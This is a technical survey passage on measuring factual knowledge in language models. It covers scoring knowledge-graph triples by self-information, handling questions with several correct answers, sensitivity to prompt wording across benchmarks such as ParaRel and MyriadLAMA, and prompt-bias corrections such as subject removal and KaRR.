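The MACE paper's claim that existing methods "collapse" on mixed questions overstates its results. Sequence probability ranked about 81 of every 100 pairs correctly on single-answer questions and 74 on the full mix, which is still far better than chance. But MACE's questions have at most six correct answers, and it scores whichever answer the model gives. A search through a knowledge graph may include relations with dozens of correct objects, and it scores every recorded object, including those the model would rarely name first.

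Matched questions give a similar result. *Why Don't You Know?* has 539 questions in several versions, including one with a single answer and one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". It scores each method's ranking, with 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order. Across five models, sequence probability averaged 0.580 on single-answer questions and 0.417 on those with several answers. All 16 methods tested did worse on average when there were several answers, although some improved slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

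### Why larger models lose more confidence

Consistency fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, but by only 5.6 points for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and therefore alternate between them, while a small model that has learned only one keeps repeating it.

Two invented models show how this works for a question with six correct answers.

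| | Knows one answer | Knows all six |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Probability of each other answer | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Confidence in the top answer | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Average self-information of the six | 4.7 bits | 2.6 bits |

Both models always answer correctly, but the better-informed one has much lower confidence. Average self-information ranks them correctly because it also covers the five answers that the less-informed model hardly ever gives. On the first answer alone, however, the better-informed model scores worse, at 2.6 bits against 0.2. Testing by confidence, or one triple at a time, can therefore make larger models appear to have more gaps.

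To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and counted the groups whose summed probability was at least 0.1. Larger models had more such groups, especially when more answers were correct. This supports the explanation, but the count includes wrong answers too. The correlation between the count and consistency also comes partly from how they are measured, since samples with more different answers agree less. The correlation weakened for Llama 3.1 70B from −0.39 on single-answer questions to −0.06 on questions with six answers, where the proposed effect should matter most. For GPT-4o, it remained strong, at −0.82 and −0.68.

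### Adding probabilities or subtracting log₂ *k*

One fix is to treat all the correct objects as a single answer by adding their probabilities before taking the logarithm. A model that spreads all its probability across the 64 correct foods then scores 0 bits. The same arithmetic is used to combine different names for one entity, but here each object belongs to a separate fact, and the model may have learned only some of them.

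Subtracting log₂ *k* from each object's score lets us assess each fact separately. The result is 0 when an object has 1/*k* of the probability, positive when it has less and negative when it has more. The table compares the two repairs for a disease with four associated genes, where log₂ *k* is 2 bits.

| Model | Probability of gene 1 | Probability of each other gene | Score of all four together | Gene 1, minus 2 bits | Each other gene, minus 2 bits |
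|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all four equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows all four, favours one | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| Knows only gene 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0 | −2.0 | 4.6 |
| Knows none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The combined score separates the last model from the others, but it can't show that the third model hasn't learned three genes, because it measures whether the model can give any correct answer. Subtracting log₂ *k* picks out those three genes, but it also gives positive scores to genes that the second model has learned and seldom gives as answers.

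The average adjusted score equals −log₂ *S* + *D*, where *S* is the total probability of the correct objects and *D* measures how unevenly they share it. *D* is 0 for an even split and about 1.3 bits for the second model. A high *D* may mean that the model has not learned some of the correct objects, or only that its training text mentioned others more often. In an early test of relations with several objects, *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2023) found that BERT gave high probabilities only to common professions when asked for people's occupations.

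Both repairs depend on a complete answer list, although subtracting log₂ *k* requires only its length. Suppose the graph records 16 of a compound's 64 foods, and a model knows all 64 equally well. The recorded foods have a combined probability of 0.25, so they score 2 bits instead of 0. Subtracting log₂ 16 from each food's 6 bits also leaves 2. A rough estimate of the answer count would still help, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the miscount. An estimate that is off by a factor of two changes the score by one bit.

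Asking the model itself how many answers are correct works poorly, at least with BERT. When Singhania and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Italy borders a total of ___ countries", it almost always predicted a number above ten. The true average for each of their seven relations was between one and ten.

They also tried to recover the answer list from BERT's ranked candidates. The best method, which took a fixed number of top candidates for each relation, reached an average F1 score of 49.5%. F1 combines the share of selected objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that are selected. Choosing the ideal cut-off for every subject would have raised the score to only 61.3%, because BERT ranked many correct objects below wrong ones or left them out. Newer models produce better lists, but a list taken from the model under test can't show which correct objects the model is missing.

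### Aggregating sampled answers

Without an answer list, a tester can still add up the probabilities of answers the model produces. Wang and colleagues do this with Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which the AUROC table lists as "aggregated samples". Its simplest form draws 20 answers and adds up their probabilities without grouping them by meaning.

On the full mix of questions, the method's AUROC was 0.767, a modest improvement over 0.753 for consistency and 0.738 for sequence probability. The method still did worse than on single-answer questions, where its AUROC was 0.805.

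Adding up the probabilities of 20 sampled answers still gives a lower score when several answers are correct, because those answers split the probability between them. The sum counts a repeated answer every time it occurs, so it can exceed one. If a model has *k* equally likely answers, each sample has a probability of 1/*k* and the score is 20/*k*. That is 20 with one answer, 10 with two and about 3.3 with six.

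Adding the probability of each distinct answer once would give a total of 1 in all three cases, provided the samples included every answer. But a model that gave two wrong answers a probability of 0.5 each would also score 1. Sampling can show that a few answers have most of the probability, but not whether they are correct.

Another way to avoid splitting probability among correct answers is to ask the model whether each answer is true. The number of other correct answers then matters less, and the probability of "True" falls only slightly as that number grows. This method ranked answers worse than sequence probability did for Llama 3.1 70B but better for Qwen2.5 32B, where its AUROC was 0.770 against 0.731 on the full mix. It requires a second run of the model for each answer.

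### Using the raw scores

Ma and colleagues look for the missing information in the logits, the model's raw scores before the softmax function. When they asked a Llama 2 model for the name of a president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents and the probability was split among them. A question about the future of the universe produced a higher probability because the model favoured one hypothesis, even though physicists haven't settled on an answer.

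Their method, LogTokU, treats large logits as evidence that the model met similar text often in training. It calculates two numbers from the *K* tokens with the highest logits. The first measures how evenly the evidence is spread over these tokens, and the second measures how little evidence there is overall:

lack of evidence = *K* / Σ(logit + 1)

When a model spreads probability evenly across several answers, strong evidence suggests that it knows more than one correct answer, while weak evidence suggests that it doesn't know any. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two tokens with logits of 30 and 28, but the lack of evidence is 2/40, or 0.050, for the first pair and 2/60, or 0.033, for the second.

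The same example shows a weakness in LogTokU, because adding 10 to every logit changes its result but not the model's output. Ma and colleagues reply that training limits the size of the logits, since the usual training loss can be rewritten as a sum of terms, one of which acts as a restraint. But the sum still equals the original loss, which stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the model to produce higher logits for familiar questions. The logits may be higher in practice, but only experiments can establish that.

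LogTokU has done well in experiments so far. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.736, compared with 0.648 for probability and 0.665 for entropy. Another test is closer to the present problem because it allows several correct answers. Models labelled the emotions in tweets and used an uncertainty measure to decide when to add a second label. LogTokU scored best for all six models, leading entropy by 11 points for Llama 2 13B and by less than 2 for the smallest Llama 3 model.

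LogTokU needs access to the logits, but not an answer list or repeated sampling. Neither test used triples from a knowledge graph. Even if strong evidence reliably meant that a model knew several answers, the tester would still need to check whether a particular recorded object was among them.

### Narrowing the question

A more specific prompt can have fewer correct answers. The Nobel Prize in Physics has 229 recipients in the training data that *REAP* describes, so a model that knew them all equally well would give each a surprisal of 7.8 bits. Perl and Reines shared the 1995 prize, so adding that year to the prompt lowers the best possible average to 1 bit.

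*REAP* splits questions about awards into several questions covering different periods, because a single request for hundreds of names misses many of them. Its F1 score for this relation was 0.25 on a validation set with only ten awards, and fell to zero without the splitting step.

Narrowing the prompt to one answer requires details such as dates, which a knowledge graph may not include. It also changes what the tester measures. If a model has learned that Perl won the prize but not when, the narrower prompt would make a known fact look like a gap.

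### Incomplete and outdated graphs

Complete answer lists are rare. For MACE, Wang and colleagues started with 8,422 awards from Wikidata and kept 175 after automatic filters and expert checks. They kept only awards with one recipient a year and an unbroken record, because many other lists lacked names. Across all areas, the experts removed 19% of the subjects that had passed the automatic filters.

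If a correct object is missing from the graph, the search never tests that fact, and the model's knowledge of it takes probability away from the recorded objects. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for comparing language models with knowledge graphs, gives the example of two triples about where Barack Obama studied, one for Columbia University and one for Harvard Law School. With two correct objects, the lowest possible average is 1 bit. But Obama also attended Occidental College, so a model that knows all three would give each about 1.6 bits. If the graph lists only one of them, a tester may mistake the other two for errors.

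KGLens reduces this problem by taking its answer lists from all of Wikidata, even when it tests only a small part of the graph. For entities with ten or more links, it also switches to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given person studied at a given university, so that correct objects don't compete with each other. But to make a question with the answer "no", KGLens picks an object that Wikidata doesn't list for that subject. If the list is incomplete, the statement may be true, and a model that correctly answers "yes" would be marked wrong.

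When an entry in the graph is out of date, a model's correct answer can look like a misconception. For example, if the graph still lists a former prime minister, a model that has learned the successor's name will give the recorded name a low probability and the successor's a high one. Checking the model's top answer in a recent source before training on the recorded one can catch these errors.

The opposite case, where the facts are newer than most of the model's training text, produces real gaps. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did worse on films released after 2020, which fits with most of their training text coming from before September 2021. A graph can be a good source of new facts for such models, as long as its entries have dates.

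### Subjects that share a name

A knowledge graph gives each entity its own identifier, but a template normally includes only the entity's name. Zheng and colleagues give the example of two cities called Waterloo, one in Ontario and one in Iowa. Canada and the United States are both reasonable answers to "Waterloo is a city in ___", but each triple records only one of them.

A question with an ambiguous subject also seems to have two correct answers, but it tends to make a model look certain, sometimes of something false, whereas several correct answers to a clear question make a knowledgeable model look uncertain. When *Why Don't You Know?* removed the details that identified what a question was about, models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. They were less uncertain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions. If a model interprets "Waterloo" as the city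 in Ontario, the recorded object for the city in Iowa scores many bits, as in the case of the two footballers called Ronaldo.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarifying ambiguous questions greatly reduced uncertainty, but had little effect where the model lacked the knowledge. A tester could therefore add a short description of the subject to the prompt for each suspected gap and measure the model's uncertainty again. If uncertainty falls sharply, the name was probably ambiguous.

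The description mustn't contain the answer. KGLens includes entities' other names in its questions, such as "Waterloo, Iowa". That name helps with a question about the city's population but gives away the answer to a question about its state.

Information about ambiguity is also useful when the prompt isn't rewritten. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining this information with uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.904 on TriviaQA.

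*REAP* instructs the model to distinguish small venues from larger ones with similar names when it gives a stadium's capacity, but the model still often confused them. Its F1 score for capacity was only 0.23, partly because the scoring rule rejected any number more than 5% away from the recorded one.

### Relations with no answer

Some subjects have no correct object for a relation. New Zealand has no land borders, a living person has no place of death, and a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. After "New Zealand shares a land border with ___", a language model still divides its probability among possible continuations. If the candidates come from a fixed set, one of them ranks first even though all are wrong.

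The LM-KBC challenges and their 2026 successor, the AKBC shared task, include questions with several correct answers. A system must return every correct object for a given subject and relation. The 2026 task has six relations, limits models to 32 billion parameters, and does not allow further training or access to outside sources.

*REAP* uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral and adds a step called an empty-set gate. Before naming a place of death, for example, the model must check whether the person is still alive. It returns an empty list if the person is alive or if it lacks enough information. Removing the gate lowered the average F1 score on the validation set from 0.65 to 0.57. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for places of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges, because the model invented answers.

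Under this rule, an empty list can mean either that the model has learned there is no answer or that it hasn't learned the answer. For a living person, the empty list counts as correct in both cases, so a good F1 score doesn't show that the model has learned the person is alive.

Self-information can't detect these errors because the graph records no object to score. A missing triple doesn't prove the model wrong either, because the graph may be incomplete. SENATOR follows only the links in its graph, so if a model wrongly treats a living person as dead, the search has no triple that would lead it to the mistake.

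## How much does the wording of the prompt change the score?

Even when a fact has only one correct object, the wording of the prompt affects which other words get some of the probability. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave BERT three prompts about DirectX, a set of Microsoft programming tools. The table converts their results from logarithms, assumed to be natural.

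| Prompt | Probability of Microsoft | Self-information | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ___" | 0.11 | 3.2 bits | Intel, 0.35 |
| "DirectX is created by ___" | 0.11 | 3.2 bits | Intel, 0.10 |
| "___ released the DirectX" | 0.17 | 2.6 bits | They, 0.09 |

BERT gives Microsoft almost the same score with "developed" and "created", but its top answer is Intel with "developed" and Microsoft with "created". Changing the wording can therefore correct BERT's top answer while barely changing the self-information of the recorded object. In the last prompt, the nearest competitor is a pronoun, which fits the sentence but doesn't answer the question.

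### Why the same meaning gets different probabilities

Language models learn facts from particular sentences, and a prompt that resembles those sentences may be more likely to get the model to produce the fact. Youssef and colleagues suggest this as one reason some paraphrases work better than handwritten templates. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that replacing LAMA's "[X] is a subclass of [Y]" with the more common phrase "[X] is a type of [Y]" raised BERT's accuracy by 22.7 percentage points.

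The wording also affects what type of answer the model gives. A year, a city or a country can follow "was born in". *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Khan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on a physicist's year of birth with the prompt "Peter Grünberg was born in", and the model continued with "Munich in 1939". The year was right, but "1939" would have scored poorly directly after the prompt because the model put a city there.

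A prompt's grammar can rule out the answer recorded in the knowledge graph. The largest improvement that Jiang and colleagues list, 60 points, came from replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]". They attributed such gains to simpler syntax. Adolphs and colleagues found a more specific cause. The graph records religions as nouns, such as Islam, but the original template calls for an adjective, such as Islamic, so a model that knew the answer and wrote grammatical English would have been marked wrong.

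Very small changes in wording can matter too. Changing "plays in [Y] position" to "plays at [Y] position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points, and changing "was created in" to "is created in" raised it by 10 points. Across all their prompts, Jiang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.25) between how much two wordings differed and how often one succeeded where the other failed.

Tuning a model for chat can also change its score. The chat format surrounds the prompt with markers that show where the user's message ends, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the sentence. If the reply begins "The answer is", the object comes several tokens later than the tester expects. Base models have trouble with instructions. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, told models to fill a blank with one word. The base version of Llama 2 7B did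 so 48% of the time and the tuned version 91%, but the tuned version was less accurate (29% against 34%). Khan and colleagues also found lower accuracy in almost all the tuned models they tested, using prompts with no instructions, so awkward formatting is unlikely to be the only reason.

### From prompt mining to ParaRel

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how much of BERT's poor performance on LAMA came from LAMA's templates, so they looked for better ones in two ways. The first, prompt mining, searches Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and keeps the words that connect them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]". The second translates an existing template into German and back to produce paraphrases. The researchers then used separate facts, about 950 per relation, to find which templates worked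 best.

Using the best single template for each relation raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 43.9%. Accuracy was 56.1% if a fact counted as correct when any template succeeded. Mining can also produce unfair prompts. One of the three most heavily weighted prompts for religion was "[Y] tirthankara [X]", which contains a Jain title and so may favour one object whatever the subject.

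Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations. Experts checked the templates, and in a separate test, annotators agreed that 95.5% of the sampled pairs were paraphrases. Consistency is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer for a given fact, whether right or wrong. A relation with nine templates gives 36 pairs for each fact.

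The most consistent model, BERT-large, reached only 61.1% consistency, even though it just had to choose from a list of candidates. Its consistency was 92% for capitals but 44% for owners of companies and other things. Changes in tense and word order were enough to change some answers. Even when two templates had the same vocabulary and the same grammatical link between subject and object, the answers differed 21% of the time.

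BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it answered Madagascar when the wording was "is native to", a phrase that often describes plants and animals. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings.

How many of ParaRel's facts BERT-large knows depends on the rule for counting them.

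| Rule | Facts that count as known |
|---|---|
| Right with at least one template | 65.7% |
| Right with LAMA's original template | 48.1% |
| Right with every template | 29.5% |

### A hundred templates per relation

Zhao and colleagues built MyriadLAMA, which has 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five templates for each relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and filtered the results. They also varied the subjects' names, which gives about 260 prompts for each subject-relation pair. This approach, multi-prompt probing, can distinguish a bad template from a fact that needs a particular wording.

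| Accuracy | Average over templates | Best template for each relation | Best template for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

For Llama 3 without examples, choosing one good template per relation adds about 37 points. Changing the template from fact to fact can add another 17. Four worked examples in the same template close most of the gap between an average template and the best one, but they do much less to reduce the differences between individual facts.

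The last column probably overstates what the models know, because a model with 260 attempts at a fact can get it right by luck. If a model guessed right 1% of the time and its guesses were independent, it would be right at least once in 260 attempts about 93% of the time. Guesses about the same fact are far from independent, so the real effect must be much smaller, but such a search still needs a control like the false facts that Yin and colleagues used.

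### Are newer models less sensitive?

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. The newest, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from 2025. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and confirmed 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. The models always produced their most likely output, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences.

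Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across all versions. Results on individual questions varied much more. Up to 23% of questions got a different mark when a majority vote over all the wordings replaced the result from the original wording, and up to 47% had conflicting marks across wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports similar instability, with models giving two or more different answers to 15–30% of benchmark questions.

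Faghih and colleagues marked declined questions separately from wrong answers, so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, 21.8% of GPT-3.5's marks changed, but the model was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote. Those correct answers could account for at most 15.9 percentage points of the changes, even if they were all to different questions. At least a quarter of the changes were therefore between a wrong answer and no answer.

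Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the log-likelihoods of the answer options. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

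This is reassuring if you read a model's answers, but not if you use self-information, which is a log-likelihood. A model may answer correctly under all 12 templates while the probability it assigns to one exact string varies widely.

The evidence on facts is also weaker than it looks. Human annotators found that GPT-4.1 mini was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 88% of 50 SimpleQA questions, so its correctness varied on six. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model answered about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which would be eight out of 50, so six unstable questions are a lot by comparison. Hua and colleagues' templates also changed only the instructions and answer format, not the question, so they tested a milder kind of rewording.

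### One fact, five scores

Suppose a tester scores the triple (Marie Curie, place-of-birth, Warsaw) with five templates and a causal model. The probabilities are invented.

| Prompt | Probability of Warsaw | Self-information | Likely competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city where Marie Curie was born is ___" | 0.5 | 1 bit | Other cities |
| "The birthplace of Marie Curie is ___" | 0.25 | 2 bits | Poland, "now a museum" |
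| "Marie Curie was born in ___" | 0.125 | 3 bits | Poland, 1867 |
| "Marie Curie was a native of ___" | 0.03 | 5 bits | Poland |
| "Marie Curie was a ___-born scientist" | 0.002 | 9 bits | Polish, physicist |

The tester now needs to summarise the fact's scores as one number. The next table compares four ways to do this and adds two more invented facts.

| Fact | Five scores, in bits | Minimum | Mean | Score of the average probability | Range |
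|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie's birthplace | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Easy under every wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficult under every wording | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 2 |

The minimum score across wordings best fits the definition of a factual gap because it counts any knowledge that at least one wording can elicit. It is reliable only if no template gives the answer away and the best result isn't a fluke. Adding templates can lower the minimum but never raise it, so facts can be compared fairly only if they were tested with the same number of templates. The minimum also can't distinguish Curie's birthplace from the fact that is easy under every wording.

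The mean separates those two facts because it penalises fragile recall, but it gives Curie's birthplace the same score as the difficult fact. Using the mean assumes that every template tests the fact fairly. The "-born scientist" template doesn't, at least for a causal model, because its blank comes mid-sentence. Without that template, the mean for Curie's birthplace falls from 4 to 2.75 bits.

The average of the probabilities across templates is the chance that the model produces Warsaw for a template picked at random. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that average converts it to bits. With five templates, the result is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, above the lowest score from any single template, so one bad template has a limited effect. For ranking candidate answers, however, Jiang and colleagues got better results by averaging log probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging bits.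 They think this helps because it penalises an object that is very unlikely under even one template. But they had already removed the weaker templates, and without that step this method could penalise the right answer.

The range measures only how much the wording matters. An object that scored 12 bits under every template would have a range of 0, the same as the easy fact. *RoParQ* (2025) describes a related measure for accuracy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over three paraphrases, which rises by one each time the spread halves. A measure of spread is useful alongside a minimum or a mean but can't replace either. The paraphrase average that Kissling and colleagues found to be well calibrated differs from all of these because it describes the model's own answer.

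Some wording effects are the same for all the facts in a relation. If a clumsy template adds 2 bits to every birthplace's score, the ranking of birthplaces stays the same. But a search that adds up scores across relations, as SENATOR does, would overstate the model's uncertainty about birthplaces. Subtracting each relation's average score would remove the shift, but also any real difference between relations in the model's knowledge.

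### Probing without a template

Khan and colleagues leave out the template. To test Einstein's year of birth, they give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and measure the probability it gives to "1879" as the next item. The model has to infer the relation from the pairs. The same list works for any model, and a tester can build it directly from a knowledge graph.

Across 12 relations and four models, this method raised average accuracy from 45% with handwritten templates to 61% when the models wrote their answers freely. When the models chose from a list of candidates, it raised accuracy only from 71% to 78%. More than half of the 16-point gain therefore came from showing the models what form the answer should take.

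Much of the rest may come from the examples rather than from removing the template. The templates in that comparison had no examples, while the lists had 50 pairs. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Khan and colleagues added the templates back to the list of pairs. The bare list did about as well as the list with templates, or better with some models.

Without a template, the score depends on the examples. After the single pair "Albert Einstein 1879", Llama 2 7B answered 2007 for Peter Grünberg, the year he won the Nobel Prize. One pair isn't enough to tell which kind of year is wanted. With four correct pairs, the model answered 1939, his year of birth, but it answered 2007 again when the four pairs included wrong years.

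Khan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with a list of 200 Nobel laureates and Mistral 7B. As the list went on, the average probability of the correct year settled at about 0.85, or 0.2 bits. Replacing 40 laureates with made-up people hardly affected the other laureates' scores, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong year lowered the others' scores sharply. Examples from a graph with many errors could therefore create false gaps. However, a fifth of this list was wrong, a far higher share than Wiland and colleagues found in Wikidata, and a few errors in a list of 50 may have a much smaller effect.

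Even correct examples in the prompt don't always help. Adolphs and colleagues found that ten examples raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%, but lowered it from 16.1% to 11.5% on a separate set of birthplaces. They suspect that BERT had been guessing birthplaces from people's names and that the examples disrupted those guesses.

In *Noise or Nuance*, their entry for the 2025 LM-KBC challenge, Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha prompted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with lists of examples. The F1 score was 0.152 with examples from the right relation and some background facts written by the model. Choosing examples similar to each subject raised it to 0.162. Replacing the background facts with a sentence that named the expected type of answer, such as a list of countries, raised it to 0.183, so a few words of instruction helped slightly more than better examples. These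 are small differences on a sample of 100 questions. Changing how a program extracted answers from the model's replies had a far larger effect, raising the score from 0.152 to 0.283.

### Does recall that depends on wording count as knowledge?

Jiang and colleagues count a fact as known if the model can produce it under a suitable prompt, since a failure may show only that the prompt was poorly worded. Khan and colleagues add that a written prompt tests both knowledge of the fact and the ability to understand the question. If a neutral paraphrase leads a model to correctly name an obscure village out of thousands of candidates, stored information is a much better explanation than luck.

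In support of the opposing view, Elazar and colleagues note that a knowledge base should give the same answer however a question is phrased. A user normally asks only once, so a fact that the model would have given under a different wording is no use to them. Faghih and colleagues define the reliability gap as the difference between the share of facts a model gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under every wording. The gap is about 36 points for BERT-large on ParaRel.

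A correct answer under one wording can also come from the prompt rather than the model's knowledge. "[X] is elected [Y]" scored 7.9 points higher than "[X] has the position of [Y]", and Khan and colleagues point out that "elected" rules out jobs such as professor. Youssef and colleagues describe automatically optimised prompts that drew correct facts even from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most such prompts are unreadable strings, so this doesn't discredit ordinary paraphrases. But it shows that counting a fact as known whenever some prompt retrieves it is too generous a test, unless the prompts have to be reasonable wordings.

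*Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats disagreement between paraphrases as a practical sign of instability. It does not try to determine what a model truly knows, which it considers hard to settle directly. This sign is often enough for choosing training data, because a fact the model gives under some wordings but not others may need only more reliable recall.

An experiment by Elazar and colleagues suggests that training can improve a model's recall of facts without teaching it those facts. They trained BERT-base to give matching answers across templates, using facts from three relations, and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Training on the same filled-in templates without rewarding consistency produced more than half of that gain. Rewarding consistency alone raised the share of matching answers from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy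 fell from 45.6% to 16.9% because the model had learned to give the same wrong answers across templates.

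## Can a model be confident without knowing the fact?

A low self-information score or high confidence in the top answer can mislead testers, who usually take either as a sign that the model has learned the fact. The recorded object may be likely whatever the subject is, because it is a common answer or the template favours it, so a guess can look like knowledge. The model may also be confident in a wrong answer, which a search for uncertain answers won't find.

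### Removing the subject

A simple test for common-answer guesses has three steps.

1. Compute the self-information of the recorded object with the full prompt.
2. Remove the subject from the prompt and compute it again.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.

The result is the difference of two logarithms:

gain = log₂ P(*o* | *s*, *r*) − log₂ P(*o* | *r*)

Each bit of gain means that naming the subject doubled the object's probability. The table applies the test to two birthplaces, with invented probabilities.

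| Fact | Probability with the subject | Self-information | Probability without the subject | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, Ulm | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.001 | 9.0 bits |
| Mary Wollstonecraft, London | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.3 bits |

Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and London as Wollstonecraft's both score 1 bit. Ulm is a very unlikely birthplace until the prompt names Einstein, so the model must have stored some link between them. London is almost as likely when the prompt names no one as when it names Wollstonecraft, so the model could give it that score without knowing where she was born.

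*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes removing the subject by replacing it with a mask token, "N/A" or nothing. All three produce odd sentences, and causal models have no mask token. A tester can instead put many other people into the template and average the probabilities the model gives London, which takes more computation but keeps the sentences natural.

A small gain doesn't prove ignorance. Even if the model were certain of Wollstonecraft's birthplace, the gain from a baseline of 0.4 could not exceed log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits. When the object is common, as London is, it helps more to test people born elsewhere. If London stays near 0.4 for them, the model is probably guessing, and if it falls close to zero, the model can tell who was born there. A lucky guess isn't strictly a factual gap, because the model gives the right answer, but a search that skips low-scoring facts will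 never check whether the model has learned the fact it guessed.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies the same logic to whole passages of text. It argues that a passage's high probability is evidence of memorisation only if similar text is generally less predictable.

### Prompt bias in BERT

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found early evidence that templates drive many answers. They built a second set of facts, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA. Within each relation, every object is the correct answer equally often.

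| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT-large's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers were far more varied in WIKI-UNI, but BERT-large kept giving the same few answers. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well as the object. In more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's predictions for real subjects.

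This also casts doubt on some of the gains from better templates. For the places where people worked, "was born in" scored 40.3% on LAMA, while "used to work in" scored only 11.0%. The first template is about birthplaces, but the cities it makes more likely happen to match LAMA's answers. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) measured this bias toward certain answers as the entropy of the top answers when the subject is masked. Entropy was lower for automatically tuned prompts than for LAMA's handwritten ones, so the tuned prompts were even more biased toward a few answers.

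Cao and colleagues concluded that earlier results mostly measured how well the templates fitted the dataset, but their own numbers support a milder view. Always naming the most common object would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT-large must rely heavily on the subjects to score 16.5%. Its score may also have fallen from 30.4% partly because the facts are harder, since a set with evenly spread answers contains more rare objects.

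### KaRR

The subject-removed test has a counterpart in which the relation is missing. Dublin is a likely word in almost any sentence about James Joyce, so a model could complete "James Joyce was born in ___" correctly without having learned where he was born. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, combine both comparisons in a score called KaRR, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio:

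KaRR = √[ P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *r*) × P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *s*) ]

The first ratio measures how much the subject raises the object's probability, and the second measures how much the relation does. The method estimates P(*o* | *r*) by averaging over other subjects and P(*o* | *s*) by averaging over other relations. It also uses several names for each entity and several wordings for each relation. A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22, an average gain of about 4.5 bits. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold to match the share of facts that human judges thought GPT-2 XL knew.

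The next table uses invented probabilities again. In all three cases, the object has a probability of 0.5 when the prompt gives both the subject and the relation.

| Fact | Without the subject | Without the relation | The two ratios | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, Ulm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 and 500 | 500 |
| Joyce, Dublin | 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 and 5 | 16 |
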